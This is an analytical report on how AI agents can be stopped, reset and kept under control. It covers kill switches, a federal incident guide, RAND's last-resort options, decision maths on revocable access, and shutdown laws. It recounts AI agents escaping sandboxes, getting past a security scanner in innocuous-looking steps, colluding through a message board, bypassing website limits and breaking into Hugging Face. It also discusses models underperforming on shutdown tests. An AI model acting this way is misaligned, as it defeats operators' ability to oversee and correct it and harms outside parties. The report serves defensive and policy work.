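Someone also has to know which jobs to stop. In July, agents in separate runs cooperated through an internal message board, and the people responding didn't realise it. Stopping the agents under one identifier would have left those under other identifiers running and able to read the stopped agents' messages.

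Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company considers its customer-facing systems more centralised already, with their own tools for shutting down a deployment, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*. A copy of the weights on somebody else's computer could run without Control Room's permission. Blocking a model's output also does not end a program that an agent has already started, recall a sent message or cancel a stolen credential.

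OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures for how often the company has used it or how many of those stops were false alarms. The design is sound as described, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of how well it performs.

### Switches from other companies

Several companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, have developed kill switches for AI, according to The Indian Express. A business that buys one can use it to control only the machines and accounts it has connected to the product, which wouldn't include a server that its AI agent secretly rented.

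Switches could also be built into the hardware. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants future AI computers to have them. A switch below the level of ordinary software could still work after an agent had taken over that software, but it would not affect chips made without one.

Neither kind settles the hardest case, a system designed to evade the people trying to stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop such a system. The wholesaler's problem is simpler. Before signing a contract, she could have found out what the developer can shut down, how quickly, and whom to call at the weekend.

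### What a reset has to replace

After stopping an agent, the owner usually wants to run it again without whatever went wrong. A full reset means loading earlier weights, clearing the agent's memory, issuing new credentials and rebuilding the machines. Skipping one of these steps can undo the others. A reset agent on an old machine may find a program that its predecessor left there, and new passwords are little use if the agent's old notes explain how to bypass them.

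The weights matter more to a reset if they have changed. Ordinary use of a hosted model doesn't alter them, so the wholesaler would mainly need to replace the memory, the credentials and the machines. For a developer whose agent misbehaves during training, the weights may matter most, because training may already have rewarded the misbehaviour. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, removes what the model learned after that point.

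The earlier state also has to be clean, which is often hard to establish. The law firm A&O Shearman describes this problem for ordinary cyberattacks in *Who Decides Which Systems Come Back First After An Attack?* (2026). A backup made after the intruders arrived may contain their software or the weakness they used. Finding an earlier one takes time, and it may be weeks or months old, so restoring it loses every change made since. The firm also often finds that a company's backups depend on the same system that controls its logins, so an intruder who has taken over that system may be able to reach the backups too.

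Suppose the wholesaler knows only that her agent began planting unwanted jobs sometime in the past 180 days. If every day is equally likely, a backup from day 90 has a 50 percent chance of predating the first unwanted job. For a 90 percent chance, she would have to go back to day 18 and lose 162 days of records. Better logs would let her choose a later backup, if they go back far enough. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have traced that incident to its start.

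There may also be no clean state to return to. A reset can remove a bad habit that the agent picked up from its notes or from a stranger's instructions, but if the model had an unwanted aim when it arrived, the restored agent will have it too. An owner who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which case she is in, so a reset without new limits may just give the agent another six months to pursue the same aim.

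### The guide by NIST, the NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, NIST published a guide to incidents of this kind with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guide is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The "super intelligence" in its title is the Trump administration's term for AI.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices address what the agencies call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target.

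Before any incident, the agencies want operators to give agents no more access than their tasks need, use disposable machines, and allow connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to find mistakes in these controls often. The agencies warn in particular about copying model weights and running a model where nobody is monitoring it. Either could put an agent beyond the reach of a system like Control Room.

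When something goes wrong, the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, then check whether the paused agents took part or have the same fault. This would have helped in July, when OpenAI's staff treated connected events as separate. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also recommend a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. An agent would then gain nothing by disabling the monitor.

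Before rebuilding anything, the operator has to preserve the evidence, including the weights, intermediate checkpoints, logs and actions that safeguards rejected. Erasing the agent's machine may also erase the only record of which outside systems it reached, which is a reason to resist the wish to wipe everything as quickly as possible. People should verify the important facts and use models from a different family to cross-check them, since those models may be less likely to have the same blind spots.

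Recovery starts from verified copies of the weights, the harness and the tool settings. Before restarting, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The operator can test those controls by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Senior leadership then has to accept the remaining risk.

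For incidents during training, the agencies add a condition of "training-safe recovery", meaning that the repair should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Simply penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it would carry that risk.

The Mitiga co-founder criticises the guide for focusing on laboratories. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and by this count about half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The guide tells developers to notify affected outsiders and share timelines and transcripts with them, but it offers little help to a company that finds a stranger's agent in its systems.

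The second criticism is more relevant to the wholesaler. The guide lists the model, the harness, the machine and the network as layers to monitor, but it leaves out accounts and access tokens, through which a working agent does most of its work. When an agent runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor holds the transcripts, so the wholesaler has to rely on the records of the accounts the agent uses. This criticism comes from a security company with a commercial interest in making it, but it is still valid.

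### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

All of these measures assume that people know roughly where the agent is running. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American policy research institute, considers which measures might remain if they don't. He imagines an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He covers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

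The most destructive method is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above ground would induce strong voltages in wires below and might damage the computers and power systems the AI depends on. The field is strong enough to do this only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce more than 75 percent of the peak field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

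Many computers might survive even the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions. A windowless metal building reduces the field inside it tenfold, and data centres may be better shielded than homes and hospitals. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulse might also harm people's ability to fight the AI more than it harms the AI. Vermeer concludes that using such a pulse may not be a viable option.

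A second possibility is to shut down the internet. One way would be for the largest network companies to all withdraw, at once, the information they share about which addresses they can reach. This would make almost the whole internet unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all these companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad.

Another approach would target the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This would be easier to arrange, because only twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States, but it would probably achieve less. Other computers keep copies of the directory's entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The AI might not need the directory at all, since a program can remember the numerical addresses that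 people can't.

Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and companies' private cables would still carry some of the remaining traffic. Disconnection would not remove the AI from the machines it was already running on, and people would have to find and clean those machines without the internet.

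The third option is to send other software after the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would look for copies and delete them. The hunters could run on whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to use whatever computers it could find. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might be hard to control afterwards. He considers these tools more promising than the other two options, although they are highly speculative and nobody has built them.

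This is a preliminary study of an extreme case. It leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, which would do far less damage and would be the natural choice while the AI was still in a few known places. It still gives a strong reason not to count on a remedy once an AI has spread worldwide. Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate in advance and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

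### When stopping costs too much

A government that shut down the internet would also interrupt banking, traffic control and emergency services. Anyone who depends on an agent faces a smaller version of this problem.

As the wholesaler comes to depend on the agent, she needs stronger evidence of misbehavior to justify stopping it. Suppose that a misbehaving agent would cost her $100,000 and that stopping it now would prevent the loss. In the first week, stopping it would cost $500 for a day of phone calls to suppliers, so she should do so if she thinks there is more than a 0.5 percent chance that it is misbehaving (500 / 100,000). By the sixth month her purchasing staff have left, and stopping the agent would cost $40,000 in lost sales and temporary workers. She should now stop it only if she thinks the chance exceeds 40 percent. The same alert could justify stopping the agent in the first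 week but not in the sixth month, even though the agent may be just as dangerous. Each step towards dependence may have saved her money, but the monthly totals don't include the rising cost of stopping the agent.

Organisations sometimes stop systems at great expense. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined the remaining workloads one at a time. The company says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause shows that a developer can bear such expense and delay after a public incident, but it is weaker evidence of what a developer would do on suspicion alone, or if the shutdown also cut off millions of paying customers.

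Infrastructure operators face the same difficulty with other kinds of failure, and they deal with it by keeping a fallback in working order. In May 2026 CISA began a programme called CI Fortify, which asks water, energy and transport operators, among others, to prepare to run safely for weeks or months while cut off from outside networks. It also asks them to identify the customers who most need their services, back up important files, and practise working by hand. The preparation need not cover every system, because in A&O Shearman's experience an organisation may need only 20 to 30 percent of its systems for a minimum level of service, though many don't know which ones.

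Plans like these are hard to trust until someone tries them. Matthew Rogers, a CISA expert quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, says, "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work." He warns that short tests of separate parts can mislead, although he thinks organisations can start small.

The wholesaler could switch her agent off for one week every quarter and have someone order the stock by phone. This would cost her some money and leave a few shelves empty, but it would make a real shutdown less disruptive. It would also show her whether the switch stops everything the agent has set up. If a lorry arrives the following Monday full of packaging that nobody ordered by phone, a rented server is still placing orders.

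## Deciding whether to grant access that cannot be withdrawn

Each time the wholesaler lets her agent do more, she also decides how easily she could reverse that step later. For an ordinary business risk, she might compare the expected gain with the expected loss and go ahead if the gain is larger. If she can't reverse the step, this comparison leaves out the value of being able to change her mind.

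### The value of an open option

Economists worked out this value in the 1970s for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. The owner can wait and build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that a positive expected profit is not enough to justify building, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because building also gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Claude Henry (1974) similarly found in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people who replace each uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible choices too readily.

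Suppose building will turn out to be worth either +10 or −8, with equal probability, and the owner will know which by next year. Building now is worth +1 on average. If she waits, she can choose to build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus whatever she loses by delaying a year. She should therefore wait unless she would lose more than 4 by delaying, even though building now has a positive expected value.

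Waiting has no such advantage if the information never arrives or couldn't change the decision. Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone builds. This assumption often fails for AI agents, because some of their faults appear only in use. An owner may then learn more by giving an agent limited access that she can withdraw than by refusing it access and waiting.

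### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. An AI has a 5 percent chance of having harmful goals. If it is harmless, a year's access brings its owner a benefit of 12, in thousands of dollars. If it is harmful, it brings no benefit and does 300 of harm unless somebody stops it. Irrevocable access is worth

0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 300 = −3.6.

Refusing access is worth zero, so the owner should refuse.

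Now suppose that she can withdraw access. She catches a harmful AI 80 percent of the time, after it has cost her 60, and misses it 20 percent of the time, when it costs the full 300. A harmful AI then costs her 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 108 on average, and access is worth

0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 108 = +6.

The AI is exactly the same in both cases, and so is the evidence about its goals.

If a harmful AI causes an average loss of *L*, the owner breaks even when the chance of harmful goals is 12 / (12 + *L*). This is 12/312, or about 3.8 percent, for irrevocable access and 12/120, or 10 percent, for access she can withdraw. Evidence that leaves a 5 percent chance of harmful goals therefore justifies granting access she can withdraw, but not irrevocable access.

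She could also wait three months for a test and then connect the AI for the remaining nine, which would reduce the benefit from 12 to 9. The table assumes that harmless AIs always pass, that she rejects any AI that fails, and that a harmful AI can do as much damage in nine months as in twelve.

| Decision | Value of irrevocable access | Value of access she can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Connect now | −3.6 | +6 |
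| Wait for a test that catches 60% of harmful AIs | +2.55 | +6.39 |
| Wait for a test that harmful AIs always pass | −6.45 | +3.15 |

The useful test changes the expected value of granting irrevocable access from negative to positive, because only 2 percent of AIs are now both harmful and approved (0.95 × 9 − 0.02 × 300 = 2.55). If she can withdraw access, the test makes very little difference, because she can learn much of the same information by watching the AI at work. So when people disagree about whether to wait for better tests, the reason may be that they disagree about whether they could withdraw access later.

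A test that harmful AIs always pass wastes three months. If the owner thinks it catches 60 percent of them, she will also grant irrevocable access that she values at +2.55 but that is really worth −6.45. Waiting is better than refusing only if the test catches at least 43 percent of harmful AIs. She can't easily find out whether it does, because a harmful AI that recognises tests may pass them all.

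The value of withdrawable access depends just as heavily on the 80 percent figure. If the owner caught harm less than 30 percent of the time, she would do better to refuse this access too. The figure can also fall later, as she comes to depend on the AI. If she can no longer withdraw access, the value of granting it falls from +6 to −3.6.

A one-year comparison arguably understates the benefits of access that lasts much longer. If the benefits lasted ten years and the AI still caused only the same single harm, irrevocable access would be worth 0.95 × 120 − 15 = 99, and the option to withdraw would still raise that to 108.6. But the harm might also grow if nobody could disconnect the AI for ten years.

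### Ways to keep access revocable

An owner should be willing to give up some usefulness to keep this option. In the example, if restrictions halved the yearly benefit to 6, granting access would still be slightly better than refusing it (0.95 × 6 − 5.4 = 0.3). Some of the available restrictions reduce usefulness more than others.

The quickly expiring credentials mentioned earlier work better if the agent never holds them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company asks outside organisations that run hacking tests on its models to keep access keys outside the environment where the agent works. The company has also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Expiry can also interrupt work. If the wholesaler's login expires on Saturday and nobody is there to renew it, Monday's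 stock doesn't arrive. She may be tempted to make it renew automatically, which would remove the protection.

A list of permitted sites makes the network refuse every other address. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff have to justify each exception rather than think of every site to forbid. The wholesaler's agent could order from its dozen suppliers but couldn't reach a cheaper one until somebody added it to the list. The list doesn't control what the agent does on a permitted site, so it wouldn't prevent a ruinous order from an approved supplier.

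With read-only access, an agent can look up information but can't submit forms, place orders or post messages. For the wholesaler, this would remove most of the benefit, because a person would have to place every order the agent recommended. Software has to enforce the restriction, because a written instruction may not be enough. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. Software restrictions can also fail. OpenAI found that agents it had meant only to read the web had edited DseWiki.

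Stored copies of the web avoid this problem because the agent never contacts the real sites. OpenAI offers some business customers "offline web search", which, according to Search Engine Roundtable, uses pages OpenAI has already saved and indexed instead of a live search. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version, and the company doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by a given time. An agent could use such copies to compare suppliers' catalogues or read about packaging regulations, but not to check today's prices or whether an item is in stock.

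The owner can also let the agent work freely but require separate approval for acts that nobody can undo, using classes of reversibility like those described earlier. This keeps the agent more useful than the other restrictions do, but it takes people's time. If the agent proposes 100 such acts a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checking takes more than three hours, and tired reviewers may start approving everything.

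Approving acts one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked it, the model got past the scanner in steps that could each look acceptable. The approver therefore needs to see where the whole sequence is leading. An AI might also persuade the approver. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky recalls winning $20 by betting someone that he could play an AI in a private chat and talk them into letting him out of his "box". One game with little at stake is weak evidence about a trained employee, but an AI that can write to the approver can at least try to persuade them.

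The wholesaler can set different restrictions for different parts of the job. Her agent could research products from stored pages and order from approved suppliers up to a daily limit, while she approves new suppliers and anything that sends out customer data. She would miss some bargains, but most purchasing is routine, so she might keep most of the benefit of using the agent.

### What OpenAI did with a long-running model

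Developers made similar decisions about their own models in 2026, often after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had given the model to a limited number of employees and monitored its use, and the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was improving a small language model for a public competition. It was told to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but the competition's rules called for submissions on the public site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it. Six later record-setting entries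 cite it. The method was harmless, but by then OpenAI could not have withdrawn it even if it had been harmful.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can pause it until the user has looked.
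- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and, by 20 July, after several weeks of use, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

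Revocable access was useful here because OpenAI learned something from limited use that its tests had not shown, and it was able to act on it. The replay is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI had developed the safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every program the model had permission to end on that machine. The outcome was mild partly by luck, because the command timed out before doing anything.

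The success also covered only one way of using models. OpenAI did not monitor models' reasoning during the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in that month.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI cut live access

At the end of August, Anthropic set out stricter rules for hacking evaluations, which it follows and asks its partners to follow. By default, the test environment should have no internet access and connect only to the model, and somebody should verify this before every evaluation. The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It still allows evaluations that require the internet, but only if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

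On 9 October Anthropic went further and removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) attributes the decision to incidents in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier, and says their real-world impact was minimal.

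Many of the tasks were ordinary. When a university's online tool returned an error during a scientific analysis, one model exploited a weakness in the site to finish the calculation. According to ynet, Anthropic said that in most of the cases a model similarly met an obstacle and looked for a way around it instead of stopping. An owner therefore can't assume that live access is safe just because the task is harmless.

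Asianet Newsable reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It also tested new blocking tools, which stopped all of the reported cases. That is a minimum requirement, because Anthropic already knew about these cases and the tools have yet to face new ones. The restriction applies to evaluations, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that some of the behaviour occurred in the company's internal use of Claude.

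In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI explained why it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It uses what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web pages in which agents can practise browsing, searching and using applications. The company doesn't think alignment research, monitoring or the security of the internet is yet good enough for training with live access, and it adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI believes neither training nor most testing needs the live internet.

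The offline environment was already in use on 20 September, when a model escaped from it and contacted an outside chatbot. Using stored pages protects other people's websites only if the model can't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. According to ynet, the company added two separate blocks, says either one would have prevented the escape, and decided not to continue training the model involved.

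The agents are "offline" in the sense that they aren't supposed to reach the internet, but OpenAI can't completely disconnect the computers they run on. It kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models look for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one of these services. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and tightened network security. In UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer says that training runs need many outside resources and that thousands of researchers keep changing the environments.

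After this exercise, OpenAI said the models had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without alerting its monitors. This is narrower than claiming that no route exists, and any reassurance it gives depends on somebody acting on the monitors' alerts, which took more than two hours in September. The models also found ways to pass messages between environments meant to be isolated from each other. ynet points out that the researchers had told the models to try this and, in most of those tests, had suggested a possible channel or supplied a method. An agent without that help might find this much harder.

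OpenAI had not restored live access to frontier training by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees, and release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. In September, OpenAI had also said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It acknowledged that it could not yet make these safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

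None of this affects the wholesaler's agent, because customers can still use released models on the live web. The conditions for restoring access are also vague. Both companies have said, in effect, that they will restore it when their safeguards are good enough, which leaves that judgment to them.

### Arguments for and against granting access

On the strictest view, nobody should give irrevocable access to an AI whose goals they can't verify. The main argument is the size of the possible harm. Suppose testing has reduced the chance of harmful goals to 1 percent, the approximate floor in the earlier calculation about AIs that recognise tests. With the benefit of 12 used above, irrevocable access would be worth granting if the harm were 300, but not if it reached about 1,200, or roughly 100 times the yearly benefit. A ban may therefore be excessive for an agent whose owner can lose only what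 is on a prepaid card. It is much easier to defend for an AI that could copy itself or attack a power grid, because the harm could be thousands of times the benefit and the 1 percent is a guess.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even restricted access may not be safe, because any channel that lets an AI do useful work also lets it do harm. For present agents, though, restrictions can reduce the danger more than the usefulness. A spending limit of $500 a day hardly affects an agent that buys tape and cardboard, but it blocks a $50,000 payment.

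OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model may do, so the responsible approach is to start with limited use, monitor it closely and widen access as developers learn more. Its experience with the long-running model supports this approach for faults that appear early, such as excessive persistence. The approach works less well against an AI that behaves perfectly until it reaches the level of access it wants. It also depends on being able to reverse a step, and OpenAI itself lists the ability to pause a model or roll it back among the things that must accompany testing. The argument therefore supports widening access gradually, but it doesn't justify a final step that nobody can reverse.

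AI may need the live internet to be useful, to learn or to be tested, but that doesn't show that it needs access nobody can withdraw. The wholesaler's agent needs the live internet because it can't order from a saved copy of a supplier's website. For training, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI says that saved pages are enough, but according to UNN, nobody yet knows how well they work compared with the real web. A model that has practised only on copies will also meet live websites for the first time after training, when more may depend on how it behaves. Testers might then miss faults that appear only when a real site returns an error or a real person replies. This is a good reason for supervised trials on the live internet before release.

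Another objection is that restraint would be wise if every developer practised it, but one developer can achieve little alone. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, the future would belong to an AI from a more reckless company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by UNN, says that fully separating AI data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams to places like Iowa to work beside the machines. He calls this a huge overhead and doubts that the security benefit would justify it if only one company did it.

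How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on the harm. If the wholesaler restricts her agent, it becomes less likely to leak her customers' data, whatever her competitors do. Restraint does less to prevent a catastrophe that any developer could cause. If ten developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the total chance would be about 9.6 percent. If one of them eliminated its own risk, the total would fall to about 8.6 percent. The total could rise if the careful developer's customers moved to a company that took more risks. But a developer that shows it can train a leading model without live access makes it harder for others to claim that this is impossible.

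Anthropic says it has made decisions that put safety ahead of speed, but that stopping a whole industry from racing needs coordination between governments and companies. In August it called for the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way of pacing development as soon as possible.

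## Legal duties to keep a connected AI stoppable

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily restricted their models in 2026, and each company can lift its own restrictions. A law could make some of these restrictions legal duties. It could require developers to have a way to stop their AI and to show through drills that it works. It could also specify who has the authority to stop the AI and who must repair any damage it did before it stopped.

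But requiring an off switch by law doesn't ensure that it will work. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez compares the problem to braking a train. No law can change the physics of braking, but a speed limit can keep the stopping distance safe. Similarly, a duty to recall a model's weights from strangers' computers achieves nothing if nobody can do it, whereas an earlier duty to limit outgoing data might have prevented the weights from getting out.

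Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover an AI system while it is running. Most of the others suspend a service or limit how people may use it.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build it so that a human overseer can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The organisation using the system must appoint the overseer, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

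These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one, and no public authority can press the stop button. The European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but nobody has to confirm that agents already running on the model have stopped. A purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't give the wholesaler a stop button.

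### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control, so the duty would not have applied to a copy on a stranger's computer. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut models down.

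In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. It would apply to any company that offers others an AI system if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

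DHS could also order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The company would have to preserve the weights and logs, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then check compliance through an audit or inspection.

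Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. One day's fine at the higher rate is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, but about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers might therefore find it cheaper to pay, though DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

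The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", which may be its largest gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill didn't cover the break-in. DHS could reply that the exception applies only to controlled environments, and the agents had left theirs. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by Claude models that also happened during evaluations.

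Companies would have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days, but they wouldn't have to tell the people it affected. Outsiders couldn't obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request, so the operator of a system like the Medicare portal might still not learn of a break-in.

| Text | Who must be able to stop what | How fast | Escaped copies | Effects on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
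| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet applicable) | The user's human overseer must be able to stop a high-risk system | No time limit | Not covered | No duty to repair them |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer must be able to stop training, the model and modified versions it controls | "Promptly" | Not covered | No duty to repair them |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee in early October 2026) | Large AI companies must be able to stop their own systems, and DHS can order them to do so | Confirmation "as soon as practicable" after an order | An AI's unauthorised access to its weights can trigger an order, but the order binds only the company | No duty to repair them |

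None of the three sets a limit in minutes or hours. A company that needs a day to stop its model might comply just as well as one with a 35-second switch like OpenAI's Control Room.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). FindLaw considers its passage far from certain and doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped.

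### The Senate proposals

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions a Senate bill, announced in September 2026, that would create an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. The article does not name the bill or specify who would press the button, how fast it would have to work, or whether it would reach escaped copies.

At least two Senate proposals were under discussion that month. Bernie Sanders' Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, according to MeriTalk, prohibit AI systems that surpass human intelligence or have dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The other was a bipartisan bill involving Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, whose draft text had not been released when Semafor reported on it.

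A ban like Sanders' would try to keep an unstoppable AI from existing, so it wouldn't depend on a shutdown switch working later. The ban would still require tests that show whether an AI can subvert a shutdown command, and a capable model might deliberately underperform on them.

### Who may order a stop

In 2026, the US government forced the withdrawal of two AI models using export controls, which were not meant for that purpose. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report cited in *The Law of Stop*.

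Anthropic could cut off access, so the dispute was about authority and evidence. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method. If the wholesaler's agent had run on Fable 5, she could have been without it for almost three weeks because of a problem unrelated to her business.

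Other countries have given more thought to who may order a shutdown. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the recipient of the order has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this power would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it. He considers Vietnam's law the most complete. After a serious incident, it requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order its suspension or recall.

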